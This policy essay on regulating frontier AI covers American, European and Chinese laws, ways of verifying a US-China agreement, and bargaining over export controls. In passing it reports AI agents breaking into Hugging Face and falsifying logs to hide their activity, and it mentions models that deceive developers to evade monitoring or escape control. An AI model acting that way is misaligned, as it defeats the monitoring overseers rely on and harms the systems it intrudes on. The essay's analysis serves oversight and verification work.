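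Governments could at least learn how much China slows down when American companies do. On the assumptions above, a single 60-day wait would shorten the lead by at most two months. Evaluators could record what they learned about the model during the wait, and CAISI could compare the Chinese models released over the following months with the earlier trend. With margins of error as wide as Epoch AI's, one wait might be too short to give a clear result, but even a rough estimate of f would be more useful than the assumptions both sides now rely on.

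## How far one country's law reaches

A mandatory waiting period between model generations would need a law governing what companies do before release. At the end of 2026, no American AI law let officials order such a wait. The binding rules mostly required developers to describe their precautions and then follow them as described.

### What the law required at the end of 2026

California's *SB 53* (2025) applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with over $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model that helps someone make a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or other serious crime without meaningful human oversight,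 or escapes control.

SB 53 also requires large developers to send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment they make of the risks from using their models internally. The law therefore covers work inside a company, but it doesn't let officials stop that work, even if a summary is alarming. It also protects safety staff who report a specific and substantial danger, and their reports may be the state's best chance of learning about one early.

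A California State Assembly analysis lists amendments that softened the bill. Legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, made the summaries confidential, and narrowed some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause harm. Developers must report a loss of control only if it kills or injures someone, and other harm only if it results from a catastrophic risk. They must also report a model that deceives them to evade monitoring, if the deception shows that the danger has grown and happened outside a test designed to provoke it. An attack like the one on Hugging Face might not meet any of these conditions.

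The final text of New York's RAISE Act, the State Senate's *S. 8828*, borrows most of California's definitions. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. Large developers will also need to file a disclosure statement identifying their owners and contacts before they develop or operate a frontier model in the state. This requirement resembles a license, but the statement does not address whether the model is safe.

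The European Union's AI Act has much larger penalties. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a "systemic risk." The developer must test such a model, reduce the risks (including those that arise during development), secure it against theft and report serious incidents. But Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so a company could train a model and use it internally without meeting these requirements if it never offered the model in Europe. A voluntary code of practice sets out how to comply. The think tank Chatham House reports that most major AI companies have agreed to follow the code, but considers the code vulnerable to political pressure.

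The US federal government relies on developers' cooperation. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that Trump signed on June 2, invites developers to give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, based only on their ability to carry out cyberattacks. The order rules out using this system to create mandatory licensing. According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, an earlier version allowed 90 days, but the White House delayed it over concerns about American competitiveness.

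September's White House accord is broader, because its signatories promise to monitor their models during training as well as after release. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that the accord leaves open whether these promises will become law. The heads of Microsoft and several other technology companies attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times.

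China's binding Interim Measures for Generative AI Services apply to companies that offer AI to the public in mainland China, the analyst Poe Zhao explains in an interview with The Indian Express. Regulators can examine the data and algorithms behind such a service, and some companies must pass a security assessment before launch. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 is closer to the concerns of American safety researchers. It covers models that improve themselves, deceive evaluators or break out of test environments, and recommends that developers check safety during training. But the framework is only guidance, and it gives outside evaluators no legal right to enter a laboratory.

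| Measure | What it covers before release | Largest penalty | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Plans and confidential summaries on internal use | $1 million per violation | None |
| New York's RAISE Act (from 2027) | The same, plus a disclosure statement | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | None on safety grounds |
| EU AI Act | Development risks of models that go on the EU market | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The European Commission can seek its restriction, withdrawal or recall |
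| US executive order | Voluntary government access | None | None |
| White House accord | Promised monitoring during training | None | None |
| China's Interim Measures | Training data and algorithms behind public services | Fines under other laws | Regulators can hold up or suspend a public service |
| China's Framework 3.0 | Advice on checking safety during training | None | None |

The American penalties are far smaller than the rewards for moving fast. In the earlier example, two developers each gained $1 billion by skipping a round of safety tests. California would have to prove more than 1,000 violations, each at the maximum penalty, for the fines to exceed one developer's gain. A European fine of 3% of turnover would exceed it for a company with turnover above about $33 billion. A small penalty can still have some effect, because a company that breaks its own published plan may lose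 customers and give plaintiffs useful evidence.

### Where a law loses its hold

A law can apply to the place where a company trains its models, to the company itself, or to the market where it sells them. Moving a data center avoids only the first kind of law. New York's law covers any frontier model that a company develops, deploys or operates even partly in the state, so a developer that trained a model in Texas would still have to comply if it served New Yorkers.

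The San Francisco Standard's *Newsom signs AI safety law opposed by Meta, Google, OpenAI* (2025) cites a count by the governor's office that 32 of the world's top 50 AI companies are in California. Leaving the state might not free them from SB 53, because the law defines developers by the models they train, wherever they train them. A court might still require some connection to California.

A company could avoid a state's rules more reliably by giving up its customers there. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, warns that some services may withdraw from states where compliance is too difficult. A small service is more likely to leave a small state than a frontier developer is to leave California. Leaving the United States would be harder still, because Congress could write a law that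 applied to American companies abroad, and a developer that moved would still need chips whose export the US government controls.

Foreign developers are a bigger problem. An American law can set conditions on the models they sell in the United States, but some of those models may fall below existing thresholds. DeepSeek's R1 was trained with about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, which is one twenty-fifth of the threshold in California's SB 53 and less than half of Europe's. SB 53 would not have covered it, and Europe's stricter duties would not have applied automatically.

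Newer Chinese models may be above these thresholds, but better training methods will keep making the same abilities possible below them, as they would under MIRI's proposed cap. SB 53 requires a state agency to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year from 2027, but the legislature would have to adopt them.

Open-weight models are also difficult to control. SB 53 treats publishing a model's weights as deployment, so a large American developer has to disclose its risk assessments by the time it publishes them. Once the weights are public, anyone with a copy can remove the safeguards. Zhao notes that publishing weights may not clearly count as offering a public service under China's Interim Measures. A Chinese company might therefore be able to release a model worldwide without the assessment it would need to launch a chatbot at home. American law could punish people in the United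 States who misused that model, but it could not stop anyone elsewhere from running it.

Government projects are mostly exempt. SB 53 excludes lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk and does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. New York's law applies only to nongovernmental developers. The EU's law excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, and China's Interim Measures cover only services to the public. If a government took over frontier development to win the AI race, most of these rules could stop applying just as it was taking the greatest risks.

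### Carrying a rule across borders

A country with a large market can make foreign companies follow its rules if they want to sell there. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the European version of this the "Brussels effect." Many companies that meet European standards to sell in Europe then apply them everywhere, because making one product is cheaper than making two. Bradford says the effect requires a large market, a capable regulator, strict rules, customers who cannot easily move away, and a product that is hard to adapt for each market.

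AI meets the last condition only partly. A company usually trains a model once for the whole world, so a European rule about training could affect every copy. But the company can easily delay the release in Europe or add filters for European users. In 2024, Meta withheld from the EU a model that could handle images, blaming unpredictable regulation. A developer can also sell an older model in Europe while doing its most dangerous research with a newer one that it uses only internally.

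Chatham House concludes that the Brussels effect "has yet to materialize in AI." Many governments that might have copied the EU have chosen softer rules or closer ties with the United States or China. Regulators also lack the computing power, staff and legal authority to evaluate models independently. The EU allocated €1 billion to implement and enforce the AI Act, while industry estimates put the largest cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 at $527 billion. Inspecting models costs far less than building them, so a regulator can work with a much smaller budget if its staff understand the models. The companies' support for the code of practice is some evidence that Europe still influences them.

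California's definitions have spread further. New York adopted its thresholds, and a federal draft bill uses almost the same definition of catastrophic risk. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026) reports that South Korea's rules and China's guidance also use roughly 10²⁶ operations as a reference point. Shared definitions make national laws easier to connect later, but they do not oblige any country to be strict.

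Chips provide another way to reach foreign developers. The United States already controls some chips made abroad with American technology. It could make meeting safety standards a condition of an export license, and require American cloud companies to refuse customers who do not meet them. Cloud services are easier to control than exported chips, because the provider can cut off a customer who breaks the rules. Neither measure would affect a developer that used only Chinese chips.

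The United States also cannot sell China chips in exchange for safety rules while denying it those chips to protect the American lead. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, thinks stricter export controls would strengthen the American position if Washington ever wanted a treaty with China. They could do so if China believed the United States would relax them in return for a good agreement, but China would have less reason to offer anything if it saw the controls as permanent.

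*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Robert Trager and colleagues, 2023) proposes a system for certifying countries, modelled partly on aviation. An international body would check whether each country's laws and regulators met minimum standards, and each country would supervise its own companies. Countries in the system would ban imports of products made with AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries chips.

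A leading country could start such a system with a few allies, and each new member would make it more costly to stay out. But the proposal covers only civilian AI, so a secret military project could continue in a certified country. The import ban would also be hard to apply now that so many companies use AI. If Chinese factories used uncertified models to design their products, a strict ban could stop much of China's trade with the members. The members might not be willing to accept the lost trade themselves, which is the problem Barrett identified with harsh punishments.

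American legislators have considered a milder kind of coalition. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that, under the draft, federal agencies would work with like-minded governments to promote American standards abroad. The draft expressly excludes China, the follower whose conduct matters most.

### Whether American rules would last

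The strongest American rules in force are state laws, and the federal government has tried to weaken them. A federal statute can override, or preempt, state law. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December, President Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and withheld some broadband funding from states with "onerous" ones.

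Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports the Electronic Privacy Information Center's argument that neither the president nor a federal agency can override state law without Congress. Federal pressure may still work, since Colorado replaced its AI Act with a weaker law in May 2026, before any court had ruled on suits by the Justice Department and xAI.

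In June, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would impose federal duties and limit what states can do. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), large frontier developers would have to hire licensed auditors every six months and give them full access to records, staff and systems. The penalty could reach $1 million per violation per day.

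In return, Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) explains, states would lose for three years the power to make new laws about how developers build AI, though they could still regulate how people use it. The transparency and auditing duties would also expire after three years unless Congress renewed them. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah who opposes the freeze, said "three years is a lifetime in AI." The same objection applies to the federal duties, which could expire when models are far more dangerous.

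Obernolte and Trahan introduced the narrower FRONTIER Act in July. The original version would stop states from adding their own duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that on November 19 Trahan outlined a revision that would make federal law a minimum standard and let stronger state laws survive, so California could go further if Congress did too little.

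The midterm elections improved the chances of a federal law. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. A bill usually needs 60 votes to pass the Senate, so four Republicans would have to support it. But Trump opposes binding rules, and overriding his veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate would have to join every Democrat.

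Wiblin thinks Congress will struggle to pass a strong law over a veto unless there is an event at least as shocking as the attack on Hugging Face. Until then, he suggests putting popular measures and funding for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation into bills that are hard to veto, such as the annual defense bill. Congress could also require company staff to testify under oath about the models they are training and any safety tests they have not published. This would give officials more information without a new law, but it would not give them any new power to act on it.

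According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Congress may restrict chip exports before the new members take office. Congress could therefore protect the American lead in AI well before it passes a law using that lead to gain time for safety.

Wiblin wants California to act in the meantime. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws creating a framework for independent audits and a registry of auditors. California could do more, since so many leading developers are based there, but a state law strict enough to slow them would be an obvious target for a federal lawsuit or a preemption bill.

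### What a statute would need

To govern frontier development, a law would have to apply before a company trained a powerful model or used it internally. SB 53 comes closest in the United States, but it lets companies decide which precautions to take. Regulators would need their own access to unreleased models and the power to stop training or internal use. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* reported that Amodei called in June for a power to block or reverse releases. By September, he also wanted independent evaluators to have access during training. Chinese regulators can already delay a public launch, but that power does not clearly extend to a company's internal research.

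The penalties would have to grow with a company's revenue, as Europe's do, or the largest developers could treat them as a minor expense. The law would also have to cover American companies' work abroad, and let regulators lower the compute threshold or use tests of a model's abilities without new legislation. Government projects would need an inspector with security clearance and enough independence to stop them.

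Funding the regulator may be one of the easier requirements to meet. The June draft would authorize $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, more than the $84 million that Fist and colleagues recommended as a minimum. But the draft would authorize the money for only three years, and the center would still have to compete for experts with the companies, which can pay far more.

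A statute that met all these requirements could stop an American company from taking a risk that it would otherwise take because of competition at home. It would not bind a Chinese developer that trained its models on Huawei's chips and sold them only in China.

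## Whether a breach of an agreement could be detected

An agreement could bind the Chinese developers that American law cannot reach, but it would not deter a country that could break it unnoticed. David Sacks expects that a breach could go unnoticed. "In this case, we don't have trust and we can't verify," he said on Fox News in September 2026, contrasting AI with Cold War nuclear tensions (Associated Press, *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation*, 2026). Researchers who study verification are generally more hopeful, although few of them think the tools are ready.

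MIRI says it would help to know where AI chips are, how their owners use them, and what the resulting models can do. Inspectors would also need to know how companies use unreleased models internally and whether they take the precautions they have promised. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that testing only products on sale would miss models that a state kept private and used for cyberattacks or unsafe research.

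Some promises are too vague to check. An inspector cannot test whether a company develops AI responsibly, but could test whether a data center used more than 5% of its computing power for training last month.

### Chips, buildings and people

Chips are the easiest thing to check. Only a few companies make the most advanced ones, and training a frontier model takes thousands of them. Manufacturers could record each chip's serial number, owners could declare where they keep it, and inspectors could visit data centers and count the chips. In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues build their plans around chips because data and algorithms are harder to control.

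A rival can partly check compliance without permission. Satellites can photograph data centers and their cooling equipment, and intelligence agencies can study power supplies. Harack and colleagues value these methods mainly because they make it risky to leave a site out of a declaration. The methods show roughly how large a data center is, but not what it is computing. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, even an inspector in the same room as a computer can learn essentially nothing about its computations without special tools.

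Evaluators inside a company could see more of its safety practice, such as whether managers delay a model after a bad test result, and Anthropic and OpenAI have already agreed to accept such evaluators. Employees could also report violations. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists whistleblower protection among its mechanisms and warns that companies' own reports cannot replace outside checks. Harack and colleagues think states could relatively quickly set up checks that rely on people, but would not depend on these checks alone, because they create security problems and may be unreliable.

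If a secret project employs 200 people and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one reports it that year is 87%. If AI does most of the work and the project needs only 20 people, the chance falls to 18%. Fear of punishment would lower both figures, particularly in an authoritarian state.

### Checking a computation without seeing it

Cryptographic commitments could let inspectors learn what chips are doing without learning a company's secrets. A commitment is a short string of characters calculated from a file. Nobody can work out the file from the string, and even a small change to the file produces a different string. A company can therefore hand over the string now and prove later that it has not altered the file.

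Harack and colleagues describe how two countries could use this to check AI development:

1. Equipment in a company's data center produces commitments for the code, data and models in use, and the inspecting country keeps them.
2. The company later sends the actual files, encrypted, to a neutral data center that the two countries have built and guard together.
3. Computers there recalculate the commitments to confirm that the files are the originals.
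4. The computers then test whether the files comply with the rules, using secret tests if the inspecting country wants, and release only the results.

Inspectors could check a developer's records by repeating part of a training run and seeing whether they get the recorded result. Suppose the records divide a run into 100,000 stretches, and the developer has falsified 1% of them. If inspectors repeat 300 stretches chosen at random, they have a 95% chance of finding at least one that was falsified, using 0.3% as much computation as the original run. A developer that falsified only ten stretches would almost certainly escape detection, but it could not hide much computation that way.

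A company's internal use of its models is harder to check than training. When a company trains a large model, thousands of chips constantly exchange data, so the network traffic looks different from that of a model answering customers' questions. But a model writing code for a customer and a model writing code for its own successor could look much the same from outside. Inspectors would probably have to test a sample of what the models wrote.

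The engineering firm Amodo describes other tools in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* (Amodo, 2026). Taps could record network traffic, and meters could monitor how much power the chips use. A proof of erasure shows that a computer has wiped its memory and kept no hidden copy of a model. Each tool supports a narrow claim, so an AI company doesn't have to reveal its models or training data.

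Records that only the developer controls are not enough to detect a breach. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* cites a Reuters report that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Dong's *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues for records that reveal any tampering and show which model a company ran, what tools the model used and what it did. Dong adds that modern cryptography can prove such facts to outsiders without revealing the model. The idea has support among Chinese researchers, though that does not commit the Chinese government to accepting inspections.

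### How ready the methods are

Harack and colleagues compare what countries could verify today with what they could verify after five years of serious effort:

| Agreement | Verifiable today | After five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | The same |
| Share AI chips | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | The same |
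| Pool resources for a joint goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computation in data centers | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

A limit on frontier AI falls in the row on data centers, so Sacks is right about the present. The same row contradicts the claim that verification is impossible in principle. Harack and colleagues base their forecast on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, for example that developers can train a model across many small data centers with little loss of efficiency, and that armies and spies will use AI for work that treaties may have to cover. But the forecast also assumes that governments will make a serious effort, and it is an engineering judgment that nobody has yet tested at full scale.

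The time needed to set up monitoring depends on where the equipment goes. New features built into AI chips would take several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's computing power, and might need help from Nvidia and Huawei. Separate devices attached to a data center's network might take as little as several months to design, build and install, but the difficulty and cost of using them at scale are still unclear. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* also favors controlling the movement of information outside the chips, so that neither country has to trust the other's chips.

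Some of the technology already works. Recent Nvidia chips offer confidential computing, which lets two parties run an agreed program on private data and see only the result. Lawfare describes a pilot by OpenMined, a privacy-tools nonprofit, with the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic, and considers the approach usable at scale today. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative considers confidential computing ready at a limited scale for work that is not very sensitive, but expects extremely sensitive work to require serious investment in security. The two judgments differ partly because a pilot among willing partners does not show whether the method would withstand a hostile government. Harack and colleagues list resistance to extremely sophisticated cyberattacks as a research priority.

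The most recent joint assessment by American, Chinese and British researchers is *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). The Safe AI Forum, which organizes meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, published it on November 24. It draws on earlier cooperation between the United States and China, examines how to turn broad goals into claims that inspectors can check, and compares three approaches: oversight, proof and infrastructure. Evaluators inside companies would count as oversight, cryptographic records as proof, and monitored data centers as infrastructure.

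Shih and colleagues treat the approaches as complementary and find that the methods vary in maturity. They think practical arrangements acceptable to both countries will require more research and testing, as well as work with governments and companies. They also expect that more capable AI may call for more ambitious arrangements later. This forecast is less definite than Harack and colleagues' "within a few years." The paper's main value may be that authors from both countries examined the methods together, since a test that only one government trusts cannot reassure the other.

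An agreement would not have to wait for all of this. The blogger David (in Somerville), in *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026), writes that if countries agreed to pause training now, they would probably have to switch off their data centers and use inspectors and satellites to check. Checking that a data center is off is much easier than finding out what a running one is doing. The newer tools would let data centers restart for permitted work, which would make a pause much cheaper and therefore more likely.

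The two governments have so far agreed only on further talks and the incident hotline. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, told VOA that each country would first need to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on when to notify each other. Each government would still depend on the other to report honestly.

The hotline could still be a useful start. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) recommends building an incomplete system early, with enough authority that governments can quickly close its gaps once they have the will. It predicts that, with this preparation and secure ways to check chips, the foreseeable problems will be no harder than those nuclear inspectors have managed. Joint research may be another starting point. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical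 Rivals Cooperate?*, consider verification a suitable subject for it, and the Institute for Progress wants national AI institutes to develop the technical capacity together.

### Openness against security

To prove that it is complying, a country has to reveal information that may help a rival copy its models or choose which data centers to attack. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Civilian and military AI are deeply mixed and often work identically, so inspectors would have to look closely at a country's military and economic secrets. Nuclear technology, by contrast, has a narrow range of uses and needs infrastructure that outsiders can observe.

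Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies form an "AI cartel" to make military AI distinguishable from civilian AI, for example through special hardware or watermarks. Companies would have commercial reasons to join, such as higher prices from government customers and continued access to markets. The cartel could help control weapons, but it would do little to prevent a loss of control over AI that began in a company's ordinary research.

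Their objection is strongest against inspectors who need to read a company's files. A neutral data center that released only test results would reveal much less, but it would not remove the conflict, because the monitoring equipment could hide a device for spying or cheating. Nobody can check the entire structure of a cutting-edge chip without destroying it. Harack and colleagues suggest that the countries could build simpler monitoring devices together, using older manufacturing methods. They also advise governments to keep AI data centers away from secret military equipment, so that inspectors can visit without seeing it.

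Harack and colleagues note that new methods of verifying missiles late in the Cold War helped make possible the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces. Computations are harder to count than missiles, however, and an AI agreement would have to protect commercial secrets as well as military ones.

Countries could also delay checks until the information was less sensitive. A company might submit its files to the neutral data center three months after a training run, when a leak would do less damage. But inspectors would then learn of a breach at least three months late.

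### Undeclared sites and progress with little compute

Showing that a declared data center follows the rules is easier than showing that no undeclared one exists. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that a verification system is only as robust as its weakest part. Perfect records from every declared site would not help if a country could train a dangerous model elsewhere. The report groups more than 20 methods into six layers. Each layer covers all the necessary tasks, so one may catch what another misses.

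Larger sites are harder to hide. The table shows how long different numbers of Nvidia's H100 chips would take to match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations. It assumes that the chips run at full speed, which real training runs do not reach, and that each needs 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment. The last column also assumes that the computation needed falls each year to a third of the previous year's level, an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite.

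| Hidden chips | Power needed | Time today | Time after two years of better algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.14 megawatts | 32 years | 3.5 years |
| 1,000 | 1.4 megawatts | 3 years | 4 months |
| 10,000 | 14 megawatts | 4 months | 2 weeks |
| 100,000 | 140 megawatts | 12 days | 1 day |

A 140-megawatt site would be hard to hide from satellites. A 14-megawatt site could pass for a factory, and a 1.4-megawatt site could fit inside an ordinary commercial building. If Harack and colleagues are right to plan for training across small sites, a country could also spread its chips over several such buildings.

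Tracking new chips from the factory would limit how many a country could divert in future, but it would not limit the stock it already had. Smugglers reportedly moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia, which would amount to nearly 100,000 H100s at the 2025 price of about $31,000 each. Many of them are probably in commercial data centers that China could declare, but inspectors would have to account for the chips before ruling out a large hidden site.

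Progress that needs little compute is harder to detect. A researcher could discover a better way to train models using a few chips, and neither a satellite nor a power meter would reveal it. Using the discovery to build a dangerous model would still take chips, so chip inspections would still be of some use, but inspectors would have to find smaller and smaller sites, as the table's last column shows. If a few hundred chips became enough, inspections might also have to cover the most powerful gaming chips, which Harack and colleagues describe as nearly as capable as specialized AI chips. Countries would then depend much more on intelligence and whistleblowers.

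A limit on training computation can also miss danger at a declared site. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of MIRI use such limits as a stand-in because the field does not yet understand safety well enough to base a clear rule on it. If better methods made a company's model dangerous while training stayed below the limit, inspectors could correctly certify compliance even though the agreement had failed to prevent the danger.

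### Whether detection would come in time

Let d be the time it takes to detect a breach, r the time it takes to respond, and b the time the cheating country needs to gain a decisive advantage. The other country can prevent that advantage only if

d + r < b.

Suppose the United States and China both stop developing more capable models when China is seven months behind, about the gap that ChinaTalk reports. If China secretly continued at its normal pace, it would catch up after seven months. This is a cautious estimate of b, since catching up might not be decisive. If the United States needs two months to confirm the breach and respond, it has five months to detect it.

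In a fast scenario, where AI does most of the research and progress is ten times faster, China would draw level in about three weeks. A two-month response would then be too slow even if the United States detected the breach immediately. MIRI's draft treaty gives an accused country up to six and a half days to acknowledge a complaint and explain itself. If the United States could act as soon as that time ran out, it would have about two weeks to detect the breach.

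Suppose also that each search for hidden sites has an independent 20% chance of finding the project:

| | Slow scenario | Fast scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the cheating country to draw level (b) | 210 days | 21 days |
| Time to respond (r) | 60 days | 7 days |
| Time left for detection | 150 days | 14 days |
| Searches in that time | 5, one a month | 2, one a week |
| Chance of detection in time | 67% | 36% |

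If each search had a 50% chance of success, the chance of detecting the breach in time would rise to 97% in the slow scenario. In the fast one, it would more than double, but only to 75%. The success rates for each search are assumptions. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) calls for exercises in which people try to evade a verification system, which could provide better estimates.

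The slow scenario also leaves more room for mistakes. Fist and colleagues report that AI's cybersecurity capabilities are doubling every five months. At that rate, a breach that went unnoticed for five months would allow one doubling, which would be serious but probably not decisive. At ten times that rate, the same breach would allow ten doublings, or roughly a thousandfold increase.

Continuous monitoring could still work in the fast scenario at declared data centers, where equipment might report a forbidden computation within hours. The countries would have to agree on the response in advance, because there would be no time to negotiate. A fast response also makes false alarms more dangerous. If inspectors checked 1,000 suspicious buildings and wrongly flagged 1% of them, they would have ten false alarms to investigate in a week, and a mistake about any one might lead to sabotage or a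 renewed race.

A breach would also be easier to detect if the agreement stopped development before AI could greatly speed up research. A cheating country would then have to start without that speedup, giving its rival months to notice.

Detecting a breach in time is harder for China than for the United States. An American company that cheated would start seven months ahead and might need much less time to gain a decisive advantage than a Chinese project, which would first have to catch up. China would therefore need faster and more reliable checks on American companies than the United States would need on Chinese ones.

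## Whether rival states would join and stay

Even good inspections are no use if a government refuses the limit being checked. China and the United States both have reason to refuse, China if the limit would keep it in second place and the United States if it would have to give up its lead.

The earlier games assumed that mutual restraint leaves both countries level, but a real agreement could leave one of them ahead. Suppose it leaves the United States with an advantage worth x to it and −x to China. As before, winning a race is worth +10, losing −10 and a catastrophe −90. If the talks fail, both countries race, with a 5% chance of catastrophe. If there is no catastrophe, the United States has a 55% chance of winning. The expected results of a race are:

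- United States: 0.95 × (0.55 × 10 − 0.45 × 10) − 0.05 × 90 = −3.55
- China: 0.95 × (0.45 × 10 − 0.55 × 10) − 0.05 × 90 = −5.45

China would therefore accept an American advantage of up to 5.45, and the United States would accept parity. An agreement that froze the American advantage at 6 would fail, but both countries would prefer one that froze it at 3 to a race.

Overconfidence can make agreement impossible. If the United States thinks it has an 80% chance of winning, it will insist on an advantage of at least 1.2. If China thinks its own chance is 70%, it will concede at most 0.7, so no deal would satisfy both. After meeting Xi Jinping in November 2026, President Trump said that the United States was leading "by a lot," according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*.

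A state that trails in AI may also fear what happens after it signs an agreement. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, Mark Beall recalls telling a counterpart in Beijing that the United States and the Soviet Union took more than a decade to build nuclear coordination after the Cuban Missile Crisis. The counterpart replied that this "did not end well for the Soviet Union."

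The United States, as the leader, has a different worry. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argues that American companies have to stay at the frontier because they provide the best defense against attacks that use Chinese models. The United States may also think it doesn't need a deal. ChinaTalk concludes that the country could slow down and probably still stay ahead, which strengthens the case for regulating alone.

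### Threatening to hold China back

Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, accept that China will not agree to a pacing deal that makes it permanently second. They conclude that the United States must be prepared to threaten "throttling" to encourage a mutual deal. A threat of this kind would need four steps:

1. The United States tells China what slowdown it wants and offers to bind American companies to it too.
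2. It names what it will restrict if China refuses. The obvious candidates are advanced chips, the machines that make them, and computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.
3. If China refuses, the United States imposes the restrictions and keeps developing AI.
4. If China accepts, the United States holds off for as long as China complies.

In the example above, suppose the restrictions would cut China's chance of winning from 45% to 30%. A race would then be worth −8.3 to China, so it would accept even the frozen American advantage of 6. The restrictions would also improve the American result from −3.55 to −0.7, a gain of 2.85. But if Chinese retaliation lowered that result by more than 2.85, imposing the restrictions would leave the United States worse off, so the threat to impose them would not be credible in Barrett's sense.

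China can retaliate because other countries depend on its minerals and components. According to The Standard's *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’*, China is the dominant refiner of 19 of 20 strategic minerals, with an average share of about 70%. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports that precision-guided missiles and drones use Chinese rare earths, and that American data centers depend on many Chinese components.

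Trump has faced such retaliation before. GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate* describes China's response to his 2025 trade war as massive and effective, and says he backed down. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) says that in the truce that followed, China promised to effectively eliminate its export controls on rare earths. Ten months later, the two governments were still discussing shortages. A summary of their September 2026 summit, published in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), gives the goal as returning shipments to "appropriate levels."

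The National Interest's *Washington’s Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China’s Growing Strength* (2025) argues that fear of disrupted trade also changed American chip policy. If so, China's ability to disrupt trade can influence American policy even when China does not use it.

The benefit of throttling China's compute may be modest compared with the harm from a cutoff of rare earths, which could disrupt weapons production as well as AI. If the relationship between compute and capability described earlier holds, halving China's compute would add only about three months to the American lead.

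The United States has also used up some of its leverage without asking for restraint in return. On November 16, it restricted Chinese companies' access to American chips in foreign data centers. GZERO Media attributes the timing to a scandal at Nvidia, whose chief executive had resigned over an affair with a suspected Chinese spy. China's commerce ministry said it was "strongly dissatisfied" and threatened countermeasures, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*.

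A threat to withhold Nvidia's H200 chips would achieve little because China has shown little interest in buying them. Tech Trenches' *Why the US Wants an AI Deal With China* reports that by May the United States had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, but Beijing told its companies to pause their orders. Smuggling and foreign rentals suggest that Chinese companies still want American computing power, so a threat to cut off those rentals and chips better than the H200 would be stronger.

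Throttling looks more useful for supporting a balanced agreement than for forcing China to accept second place. Even without a threat, China would prefer the agreement worth 3 to a race, but it would do better if it kept racing while the United States slowed down. If the United States credibly promised to respond by resuming development and tightening the restrictions, China would probably do worse by racing than by keeping to the agreement.

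### Sharing knowledge in return for restraint

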